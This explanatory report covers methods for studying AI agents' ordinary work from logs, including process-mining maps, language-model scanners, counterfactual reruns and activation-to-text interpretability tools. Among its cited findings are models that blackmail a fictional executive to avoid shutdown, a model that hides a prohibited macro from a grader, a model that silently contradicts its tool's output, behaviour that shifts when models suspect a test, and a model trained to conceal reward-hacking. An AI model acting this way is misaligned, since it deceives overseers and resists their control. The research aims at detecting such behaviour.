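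Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Software can evidently get through more logs than people ever could, but Anthropic knew what it was looking for here, and web addresses are easy to search for. Nobody would have thought to search for an event like a restart that came six minutes late and worked.

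## Finding patterns of normal work across many runs

The team can't tell from a single log whether a six-minute wait is a habit or a one-off. If the agent has handled a slow database on 3,000 nights and waited on 400 of them, the wait is part of how it normally works, and the team can look for what those 400 nights had in common. Hollnagel and colleagues recommend this kind of search for patterns across ordinary events.

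So far, researchers have mostly searched agents' logs for trouble. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and sorts those that analyze logs into four groups. Studies in three groups look for anomalies, the causes of failures, or security and privacy risks. Only those in the fourth assess how well agents carry out their tasks. Safety-II researchers would recognize this imbalance, but many of the same methods also work on successful runs.

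### From traces to a map

Process mining uses time-stamped records to reconstruct how work is done. The field developed around business processes such as handling orders. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) applied one of its classic techniques to AI agents. The method is simple enough to work through by hand.

They begin by turning each message in a trace into an activity label. If the message calls a tool, the label is the tool's name. Otherwise, their rules look for an action tag or a command, and fall back on who sent the message and what type of content it has. Three invented nights of the on-call agent might look like this, leaving out the tools' replies for brevity:

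| Night | Activities |
|---|---|
| 1 | alert, status, restart, confirm |
| 2 | alert, status, logs, status, restart, confirm |
| 3 | alert, status, logs, status, wait, restart, confirm |

Here "wait" means that the agent called a timer. The gap in the trace from the previous section had no entry, so it would get no label and never appear on a map.

Next, they build a tree of the sequences. All three nights start with "alert, status." Night 1 then branches off to "restart," while the other two continue to "logs" and a second "status" before separating. The tree has 12 points, including the start, and contains only sequences that occurred.

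Then they merge all points that share a last activity. The two "status" points become one state, as do the three "restart" points and the three "confirm" points. This leaves seven states, one for each of the six activities plus the start. The map now contains a loop from "status" to "logs" and back, which a run could repeat any number of times, although no run went around it more than once. Without this kind of generalization, hardly any new run would fit the map.

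Merging also removes history. The agent waited only after reading the logs, but on the map "wait" follows "status." If something in the logs prompted the wait, the map doesn't show that connection.

Finally, they count how often each transition occurred and drop the one-offs:

| Transition | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| start → alert | 3 | kept |
| alert → status | 3 | kept |
| status → logs | 2 | kept |
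| logs → status | 2 | kept |
| status → restart | 2 | kept |
| status → wait | 1 | dropped |
| wait → restart | 1 | kept |
| restart → confirm | 3 | kept |

If a transition occurred only once, the filter keeps it only when there is no other way out of its state. This rule keeps "wait → restart" but removes "status → wait," so the finished map has a "wait" state that no run can reach. The filter is meant to remove meaningless digressions, but in this example it removed the event that a Safety-II researcher would most want to study.

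The map still helped the team find a difference between work-as-imagined and work-as-done without asking anyone. The runbook's only instruction was to restart the database, but the map has no arrow from "alert" to "restart" because the agent checked the database's status first every time.

### Replay fitness

To test whether a map describes a new run, Cho and colleagues replay the run on it and calculate:

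Replay fitness = steps the map can follow / all steps in the trace

Suppose that on a fourth night the agent's activities are "alert, status, wait, status, restart, confirm." The first two steps follow the map. "Wait" isn't on the map, so the replay skips it and stays at "status." The replay also skips the second "status," because no arrow leads from "status" to itself. The last two steps follow the map, so four of the six steps fit, and replay fitness is 4/6, or about 0.67.

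This may have been the most careful of the four runs, since the agent waited and looked again before restarting anything. Low fitness means a run was unusual, but somebody still has to find out whether it was unusually good or bad.

### How many traces a map needs

Cho and colleagues also work out how many traces it takes to see every transition at least once:

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

N is the number of traces and r is the number of transitions to find. Each transition must appear in at least a fraction p of the traces, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing any of them.

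If a transition appears in a share p of traces, the chance that N independent traces all lack it is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). With r such transitions, the chance that at least one is missing is at most r × e^(−pN). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for N gives the bound.

One example is SWE-agent, a coding agent whose map has 51 transitions. If the rarest transition appears in about 1% of traces and a 5% chance of missing at least one transition is acceptable, the number of traces needed, N, is 100 × ln(51/0.05), or about 693.

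The number of traces needed depends heavily on how rare a transition is, and only slightly on how many transitions there are, because that count is inside the logarithm. If the agent makes some adjustment only once in 1,000 runs, the same calculation gives about 6,930 traces, and for once in 10,000 it gives about 69,300. A busy agent could produce that many, which is more than an interviewer could collect. But the traces have to come from the same kind of work, and a team that rewrites the agent's instructions every month may never collect enough under one version.

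The bound also assumes p is known, but nobody knows how rare an adjustment is before seeing it. It covers only one sighting, which isn't enough for an adjustment to pass the filter. The calculation also assumes independent traces, though Cho and colleagues found that dependence between runs raised the number needed by only about 11% on average.

### Maps of twelve kinds of work

Cho and colleagues built maps from twelve public datasets of agents that wrote code, browsed the web, operated computers and phones, or served customers. The maps had 7 to 43 states. The method always produces one state per label plus the start, so a map's small size reflects only how few labels there were.

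The maps also fitted runs they weren't built from, which is better evidence. Average replay fitness on these runs was at least 0.997 for every dataset. On the eight datasets with real, labeled runs, the maps rejected at least 99.9% of traces with shuffled steps, so they didn't fit just any sequence. Agents' work is evidently quite regular from one step to the next, even when whole runs differ. SWE-agent's 2,000 traces followed 1,730 different sequences, yet nearly all of their steps fitted a map with 25 states.

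Some of this ordering is trivial. A tool's reply normally follows the tool call, and in one of the customer service datasets it followed 100% of the agent's order lookups. A regularity like that comes from the software and doesn't show how the agent handled the customer.

The researchers then used the maps to predict which runs had failed. They scored these predictions by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Results across the nine datasets ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, with the highest for a telecom support agent.

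These predictions relied on details of each state, such as how often the agent visited it, how many errors occurred there and how surprising the next step was. Replay fitness alone scored about 0.50. Nearly every run had a fitness close to 1, so there were too few departures from the usual path to tell whether they are harmless.

Predicting failure is a Safety-I use of the maps, but comparing the maps of successful and failed runs is more interesting for Safety-II. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, the two maps had the same structure and differed only in how often agents took each transition. This fits Hollnagel and colleagues' claim that success and failure come from the same kind of work.

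SWE-agent is only an apparent counterexample. Its successful runs used 9 states and its failed runs used all 25, but the 16 extra states came from rare variants in how the software parsed tool output. Failed runs had more chances to produce these variants because they outnumbered successful runs by more than five to one.

Looping back to earlier steps isn't a reliable sign of trouble. Failed runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, looped about twice as much as successful ones, but on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, successful runs looped more than failed ones. A team that treated loops as a warning based on coding agents would misjudge a browsing agent that was exploring productively.

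### Whether the harness or the model shapes the work

Cho and colleagues built one map from all the runs of four 2025 models on the same tau2-bench tasks. The map fitted each model's runs perfectly, with a replay fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that the harness shapes the sequence of work more than the model does.

The perfect score is weak evidence, because the map already contained each model's own transitions. In a stricter test, where the map was built from one model's runs and another's were replayed on it, average fitness was still 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. The four models' separate maps also shared 80% to 92% of their transitions. These figures make the claim plausible, at least for customer service agents that work with a fixed set of tools. But the researchers never gave one model different harnesses for the same tasks, so they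 didn't compare the two influences directly.

If the claim holds, a map of an agent's work partly reflects its designers' decisions. For example, if a tool requires an order number, every model must look up the order first. A safety team that finds a surprising step would then learn more by asking the people who built the harness than by asking the model, because the builders can remember why they designed it that way and the model can't.

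The sequence isn't the whole of the work, though. When Cho and colleagues trained a failure predictor on one model's runs and applied it to another's, the average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786, so the models partly failed in their own ways. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside voice agents, shows what a map of tool names would miss. Six of the seven models chose the right tool at nearly the same rate:

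| Measure | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| Chose the right tool | 82.3% to 88.7% |
| Gave it the right details | 64.9% to 78.1% |
| Reached the result the caller wanted | 42.4% to 73.3% |

An activity map would make these models look almost interchangeable, but callers would not.

### Comparing what runs contain

Labels always discard some detail. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tool that maps differently worded replies to one activity, such as asking for confirmation. That is sensible for testing a chatbot, but the discarded wording may show how an agent adjusted its work.

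*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) compares what an agent wrote at the same step in many runs. A language model condenses each piece of text into a plain sentence, then proposes features that distinguish the runs, such as the action taken or the condition given for it. Each run is recorded as a row of yes-or-no answers about these features, and a decision tree picks out the features that best separate one kind of outcome from another. A model then uses those features to write additions to the agent's instructions.

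In their small example, an agent controls access to a protected resource. Its instructions are to reject users who are "unauthorized and untrusted." A test user named Trudy is authorized but untrusted, so the answer depends on whether one problem is enough to reject her or both are necessary. The researchers asked about her 100 times and got 98 usable runs. In 58, the agent applied the rule of rejecting only users with both problems. In 37, it apologized and refused. The other three runs fit neither group.

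The feature that best separated the runs was how the agent refused, but that mostly restates the outcome. The second-best was how the agent expressed the condition, which points to the ambiguous "and." A Safety-II researcher would call this a gap in work-as-imagined, because whoever wrote the instructions hadn't noticed that the wording left a decision to the agent.

The additions to the instructions raised scores by an average of 12.4 percentage points over the unmodified agent, across four benchmarks and three budgets. But this doesn't prove that the features explained why earlier runs had succeeded. When David and colleagues used only the decision trees that predicted outcomes reasonably well, the gains were smaller than when they used all of them, so advice from trees that predicted poorly apparently helped too.

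They also haven't checked whether a different sample of runs would produce the same features. Wang and colleagues consider this a general weakness of methods that add meaning to logs, because the result depends on the analyst or the model as well as on the trace. If two analyses of the same month's work produce different features, a team can't tell whether either has found a real habit.

Another approach compares how information moved through each run. The software that Wu and colleagues built to link an agent's steps can also combine several runs into one graph. It matches steps that played a similar role, even if they came in a different order, and records how many runs support each link. The graph is closer to a FRAM model than an activity map is, since FRAM also connects functions through what one produces and another needs. Rare branches stay in the graph unless the user hides them,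 which suits the study of adjustments better than deleting them automatically. The work is at an early stage, and nobody has yet tested it on large collections of traces.

### Language models as readers

A team can also have a language model read the transcripts and report what it finds. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) explain how to build such a reader, which they call a scanner, in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. In their example, agents did worse than expected on cybersecurity tasks, and in some transcripts they refused to continue. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways. The researchers then gave a language model definitions of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had it read whole transcripts.

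Scanners also make mistakes. Some start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it. Others report content that isn't there, or lose track of long transcripts. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner cite the passage it relies on and checking samples by hand. They also suggest an "other" category for cases that don't fit the definitions. That category could matter most for Safety-II, because unexpected adjustments can be recorded there.

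*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares agents on many benchmarks, used language models, through a tool called Docent, to search agents' logs for behavior such as failing to follow instructions. People then checked samples of the flagged runs and confirmed 87% of 49 flags on one benchmark, 94% of 36 on another and all 31 on a third.

The researchers didn't measure how many cases the tool missed, because confirming a flag is much easier than establishing that a long transcript contains nothing of interest. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs contain a useful adjustment, and a scanner flags 60 runs, of which 54 are correct. Its precision is 90%, but it has missed 46 adjustments, or about one in 216 of the 9,940 unflagged runs. A person would have to read a few hundred unflagged transcripts to discover that anything was missing, and Dubois and colleagues recommend this kind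 of sampling.

A sensible adjustment is also much harder to define than the web addresses Anthropic searched for, because whether an adjustment is sensible depends on the circumstances.

### Counts without reasons

These methods are far better than interviews for covering a wide range of work and measuring how often something happens. Thousands of runs might also reveal an influence that the agent never wrote down, much as the shoppers' combined choices revealed the effect of position in the stocking experiment.

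A map also helps the team find decision points, which is one task of the critical decision method. Every state with several arrows leading out of it is a possible decision point, and the arrows show what other runs did there. This gives the team a list of real alternatives, although it doesn't show that the agent considered any of them in a given run.

The main weakness is that a label hides the cue. "Status" stands for forty lines of text, including one that shows a backup is running. The team could split the label into "status with backup" and "status without backup" and check which one the waits follow, but only if somebody already suspects the backup. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that choosing labels requires knowledge of the work, and fewer people may have that knowledge as agents take over.

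Even a strong pattern can mislead. If most waits follow "status with backup," the agent may be avoiding backups, or the backups may run at night, when a busy server delays everything. Counting more nights of the same kind would make the team more confident in the pattern but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Luck is another problem. One agent might read the status, see that no backup is running, and restart the database. Another might restart without taking in the status at all, on a night when there happens to be no backup. Both runs get the same labels and the same good outcome. David and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't a rare case. They measured how often certain faults appeared in failed and successful runs:

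| Fault | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required check | 68% | 55% |
| Left the key name out of a search | 47% | 67% |
| Repeated a search from an earlier step | 80% | 92% |

More than half of the successful runs in the first row skipped a required check. They may have succeeded by luck, or the check may have been unnecessary on those tasks. Either way, someone who copied what successful runs did would also skip the check.

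Counting outcomes across many runs can help show whether an agent avoided harm by luck. Suppose backups are running 10% of the time. An agent that ignores them would interrupt about 100 backups in 1,000 restarts. If the logs record only five interruptions, something is probably preventing restarts during backups, but it could just as easily be a rule in the harness as the agent's judgment. This calculation also requires someone to have identified backups as a hazard. Hospitals using the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had hundreds of successful treatments to count, but no reason to group them by the condition that turned out to matter.

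## Running the same situation again to find what the agent responded to

The team can separate the effect of the backup from everything else that happens at night by running an experiment that changes the backup and keeps the rest of the night the same. Counting past nights couldn't do this. An interviewer can't repeat a situation with a person in this way, because the person would remember the first time. A team can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, as long as the company can still run that model.

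### The procedure

1. Define the adjustment so that anyone can count it. Here, the model calls a timer before it restarts the database.
2. Save everything the agent had read and written, and the state of its tools, just before the suspected cue arrived.
3. Rerun the agent from that point many times without changing anything.
4. Change one cue and rerun it as many times again.
5. Compare how often the adjustment appears.

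Starting the reruns later, just before the wait, and deleting the mention of the backup from the earlier status result would be a mistake, because by then the model may have written reasoning that the backup influenced. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Thought Branches* with 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint pushed a model toward a wrong answer. For each question, they took a reasoning trace that never mentioned the hint and copied its opening sentences into a prompt that had no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint's influence had spread through the whole trace, usually gradually.

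The unedited reruns in step 3 are necessary because models choose their words partly at random. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) replayed saved points from 30 games between AI agents, with one player's wording changed. It included unedited replays because the model could respond differently to an identical prompt, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. Comparing one edited run with one unedited run therefore proves very little, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) also warns.

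### The backup in 200 runs

Suppose the team reruns the night 100 times with the original status result and 100 times without the line about the backup:

| Status result | Agent waits | Agent doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Backup listed | 92 | 8 |
| Backup line removed | 15 | 85 |

Difference = 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77

Standard error = √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.045

Margin of error (95%) = 1.96 × 0.045 ≈ 0.09

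Removing the line reduced waiting by 77 percentage points, give or take 9. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large, and server load can't either, because the server was equally busy in both versions.

The team can be less sure why the agent waited on the original night. It also waited 15 times with no backup listed, so something else can make it wait. If the line never discourages waiting, about 77 of every 92 waits (84%) depended on it, so the original wait probably did too.

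The experiment also doesn't show why the line had this effect. The agent may be protecting the backup, or it may wait whenever any job is running. Running a third version where the line mentions a harmless report instead would help separate these explanations. If the agent still waits about 92 times, it isn't responding to backups in particular.

This method answers what-if questions better than an interview does. The human engineer could only predict what she would do on a busy afternoon, but the team can change the time and the traffic figures, run the situation again, and see whether the agent still waits. People still have to judge whether waiting in those conditions would be wise.

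### Testing the reasons in a reasoning trace

The same approach can test whether something the model wrote affected what it did. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used 20 reasoning traces, averaging 144 sentences each, from difficult math problems. They reran the model 100 times from each sentence and compared its final answers when it kept the sentence with those when it wrote something different. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than calculations did.

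In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits a number has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, where it began converting the number to decimal. This led it to the right answer, 19. An older method, in which the model is interrupted and has to answer immediately, didn't show that this sentence mattered, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation when interrupted there. An on-call agent's most important step may also be an early decision about what to check, well before the wait.

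Macar and colleagues used reruns to study why models sometimes blackmail an executive in a fictional scenario. In the scenario, an AI assistant learns that the executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The models' traces include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." The researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models and reran each sentence 100 times. If they deleted an idea only once, a model might write it again a few sentences later, so they kept intervening until it stayed out.

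Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect. Someone who only read the traces could easily have taken self-preservation for the motive. Macar and colleagues caution that their test covers only what the models wrote, so it can't rule out an unwritten motive.

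They also found that the way researchers edit a trace affects the result. When they inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the models mostly carried on as before. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A team that used only handwritten edits might wrongly conclude that a consideration made no difference. Changing a tool result partly avoids this problem, since the model doesn't write tool results, but the new version must still look like something the tool would return.

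Written reasoning can strongly influence an agent's actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested 396 pairs, each combining the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. The models gave the action that matched the inserted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action they had originally taken on that prompt.

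### Whether the adjustment helped

Reruns can also show whether an adjustment contributed to success. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, applied the same idea to failures in a simulated back office of an online shop. They took 62 runs in which an agent had failed and had other models each propose one replacement action. They restored the state just before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue five times. Because the agent might have recovered anyway, they also repeated its original action as a placebo and let it continue five times. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo.

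A Safety-II team could reverse this design by taking a successful night, simulating it repeatedly with an immediate restart instead of the wait, and counting how often the backup fails. If the backup usually survives, the wait was harmless but unnecessary. Canale and Soulis note that an action that fixes a run need not correct the original cause of the failure. Similarly, an adjustment can be essential to success on a particular night even if something else would also have worked.

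### Restoring the situation

The team can rerun the situation 200 times to find out what prompted the wait without restarting a live database, because it can stop each run as soon as the model requests a timer or a restart. But if the model runs more queries first, the team has to supply the results, and it can't rely on the real database, which has changed since that night.

A byte-identical copy of a saved state may still be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. Runs from byte-identical copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies didn't include the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls would fail, and saving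 that position fixed the problem. Five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so only a comparison with the original run revealed the error.

The differences never changed the final score, but the test used a fixed script instead of a model, so nobody knows how much such errors would affect an agent. The on-call agent's first status query got no reply for 30 seconds, and an agent might well act differently if a tool fails in one replay and works in the next.

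Another solution is to have a language model imitate the tools. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with records of employees' coding agents. They gave the imitator the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model, shown a real run and a simulated one, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the imitator didn't have these resources.

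A convincing replay can still give wrong answers. The same study replayed ChatGPT conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The prediction was 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the real one.

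Replays also become harder to compare after the first changed decision. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action a web-browsing agent had chosen and ran the agent again. At the next step, the original and new runs chose the same action only 28% of the time and were already on quite different web pages. The team can count waits reliably because the wait comes soon after the cue. It would have more trouble tracing a decision forty steps later back to one line of status text.

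### Choosing cues and combining them

The team can only change a cue it has thought of, but a language model can help suggest cues. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an investigator model looks for unexpected behavior in another model's responses, suggests causes, and tests them by editing the prompt. It runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior, with 30 responses per experiment. In one case, the investigator model's explanation for a coding error was that misleading parameter names had caused it, which implies that renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The researchers rely on the measured outcomes but don't treat the investigator's written explanations as established, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

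The team could instead remove each item in turn. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) did this with search results, deleting one of ten documents at a time and rerunning the agent from that step. For a forty-line status result, 100 reruns per deletion would take 4,000 runs, plus 100 unedited ones. Deleting each line in turn would find a single line that matters, even if nobody had suspected it. It wouldn't find the effect of something missing from the text, such as a warning the agent expected.

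Deleting one item at a time fails when causes interact. Suppose the agent waits only if a backup is running and traffic is low. If either condition changes, the agent no longer waits, so each appears fully responsible. Now suppose a running backup or a note advising against night restarts is enough by itself to make the agent wait. If both are present, removing one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant.

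*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles such cases by measuring each step's effect in many combinations of steps and averaging the results. In an artificial test where two steps caused a failure only together, this method gave them nearly equal credit, 0.44 and 0.45. But the number of combinations doubles with each cue that can be present or absent. Ten cues make 1,024 combinations, and running each one 100 times takes 102,400 runs. Sampling only some of the combinations takes fewer runs but is less precise.

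Some combinations also make no sense, such as afternoon timestamps with traffic typical of 2 a.m. Mayne and colleagues found that an earlier method for editing patient descriptions produced medically inconsistent descriptions, so they compared real cases instead. An operations team could choose real nights from its logs that differ in only one or two respects, but it would have less control over what varies.

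Smaller effects need more runs too. If the agent waited in 50% of runs with a cue and 40% without it, 100 runs of each version would give a margin of error of about 14 points, more than the 10-point difference. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 750 runs of each. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computing required as the main limitation of their approach, and 100 reruns for each sentence of a 144-sentence trace comes to 14,400. Most teams will have to reserve this method for adjustments that appear often in their logs.

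### When the model recognizes a test

A model may notice that a replay is a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) used a tool that translates a model's activations into text. For 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, that text indicated that Claude was aware of being evaluated. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned any suspicion. In real conversations on claude.ai, it was under 1%.

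Anthropic warns that the readings can be wrong. The comparison is also between coding tasks and ordinary conversations, so the kind of work may explain part of the gap. But Williams and colleagues found a large gap with a different method. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The figures for the standard tests are much higher than 26% partly because the researchers asked directly, and a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works.

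Awareness of being tested is a problem only if it changes behavior, and OpenAI reports that it has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. An on-call agent that suspects a test might restart the database immediately because it assumes no real data is at risk. It might also take the backup line for a trap and wait to show that it noticed. If suspicion changed the agent's chance of waiting by the same amount in both versions, the effect would largely cancel out when the team compares them. But a suspected trap would add waits only in the version that lists the backup, so the 77-point difference could overstate how much backups influence the agent in a real incident.

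The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between tasks and environments that make an agent suspect it is being tested. Suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable when researchers test for dangerous behavior, because the scenarios are so unusual. Safety-II has an advantage here because it studies ordinary tasks, such as dealing with a slow database. The environment is a bigger concern for a replay, since the clock might read 3 p.m. when the alert came at 2:14 a.m., or the copied database might have "test" in its name.

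Starting from real records helps keep the model from suspecting a test. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, all three of their measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. But they regenerated only the next response in each conversation, and a long agent run gives the model more chances to notice something odd.

Replaying a night with a newer model adds another clue that the situation is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the model that originally wrote a transcript affected whether other models took it for a test, even after the researchers had regenerated the last nine messages. The team should therefore use the same model that worked that night.

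The team can also check its replays against real work. It could rerun 100 past nights on which a backup was running, once each and without edits, and compare the number of waits with the number in the logs. If the agent waited on 60 of the real nights but in 90 of the replays, it is behaving differently in the replays, either because it suspects a test or because the copy is inexact.

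## What interpretability tools can recover about why a model adapted

Rerunning the night without the backup line can show that the line makes the agent wait, but not how the model used it. Researchers can use interpretability tools to look for this in the model's activations. These tools don't rely on the model's own reports, which is an advantage because models report their own states poorly.

Two of these tools come closest to answering questions such as why the agent waited. An attribution graph traces the computation that led to one piece of output, and a natural language autoencoder turns activations into English.

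### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used an attribution graph to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Building a graph takes five steps:

1. The researchers train a more readable substitute for part of the model. It consists of features, units that each respond to something people can usually recognize, such as a number ending in 6.
2. They run a prompt and record which features are active.
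3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
4. They drop the weak contributions and group similar features, which leaves a diagram that leads from the prompt to the answer.
5. They suppress some of the features in the original model and check that its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

The graph contained two paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

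When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. It had actually used the two-path method. Both methods give 95, so checking the answer could not have exposed the mismatch. The difference matters for predicting mistakes. Carrying should go wrong mostly in long sums with many carries, whereas the two-path method should go wrong whenever the estimate is off by more than five.

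Attribution graphs are hard to apply to an agent's overnight work. Each graph explains one piece of output, and the readable substitute matched the original model's output in only about half of cases. In 2025, the researchers needed a few hours to interpret a graph even for prompts of a few dozen words, which are shorter than the forty-line status result in the database example.

### From activations to text and back

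Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool whose output anyone can read. It uses three copies of the same model:

- The target is the model under study. It reads a text, and the researchers take one activation from it, meaning the list of numbers at one word and one layer.
- The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word and writes a description of it, a few short paragraphs long.
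- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

The researchers leave the target unchanged and train the other two copies together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation more accurately, so the verbalizer's descriptions come to contain more of the information the reconstructor needs.

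They measure the match by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations / squared error of always guessing the average activation)

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only two. The average activation is (1, 1), the one under study is (3, 4), and the reconstructor produces (3, 3). The reconstruction's squared error is 0² + 1² = 1, while guessing the average gives 2² + 3² = 13. FVE is 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92. If the descriptions contained nothing specific to each activation, FVE would be about 0. The tools in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

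A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is true, or even that it means what it appears to mean. Training rewards only the match, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

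The verbalizer's initial training is a bigger worry. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. The verbalizer therefore started out with one model's guesses about how models think, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

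Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it," the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and adjusting related words. They then converted the original and edited descriptions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. With a strong enough edit, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit," and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and one line ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat."

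### The unexplained switch of language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Of the published cases, this is the closest to an everyday operational question, because the behavior was odd, it recurred, and nobody knew its cause.

The researchers applied the tool to five transcripts in which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and almost never referred to other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The user's mention of vodka probably did not cause the switch, since the references to Russian began before that word and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne."

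The signal appeared so early, often before any plausible clue, that the researchers suspected the training data. They guessed that some of it paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language. They later found training data that matched this description.

This flaw would have been hard to find with logs and reruns. It was in the training data rather than the conversation, so removing suspicious words from the conversation might not have helped, as in the vodka case. The tool supplied a hypothesis that nobody had to think of beforehand, and a check of the training data confirmed it. Only the company that trained the model could do that check.

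### A correct answer that ignored the tool

Another case in the same study looks more like an adjustment in the Safety-II sense. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. It got the right answer by departing from the procedure, so anyone counting only outcomes would have recorded an ordinary success.

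The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later returned to that answer. References to deception appeared only at the final answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone. To check this account, they built an attribution graph, in which a feature for "ends in 91," active from the original question onward, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. They suggest using descriptions to generate hypotheses and slower methods to test them.

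A team with both results would still want to know when the model overrides its tools, because relying on its own arithmetic helps when the tool is broken but not when the model has miscalculated.

The tool can also detect shortcuts that a model conceals. Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and set a variable in its script to state that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not. Hoffman's point that experts often do things they are not supposed to do seems to apply here, though the investigators did not need the model's cooperation to discover the shortcut.

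### Searching for a planted motive

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden motive in a model and test whether an investigator can find it. The target here was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide doing so.

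The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that the target's odd habits came from the target's knowledge of these biases. Anthropic reports that without access to the training data, investigators with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time. Investigators without the autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the investigator got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

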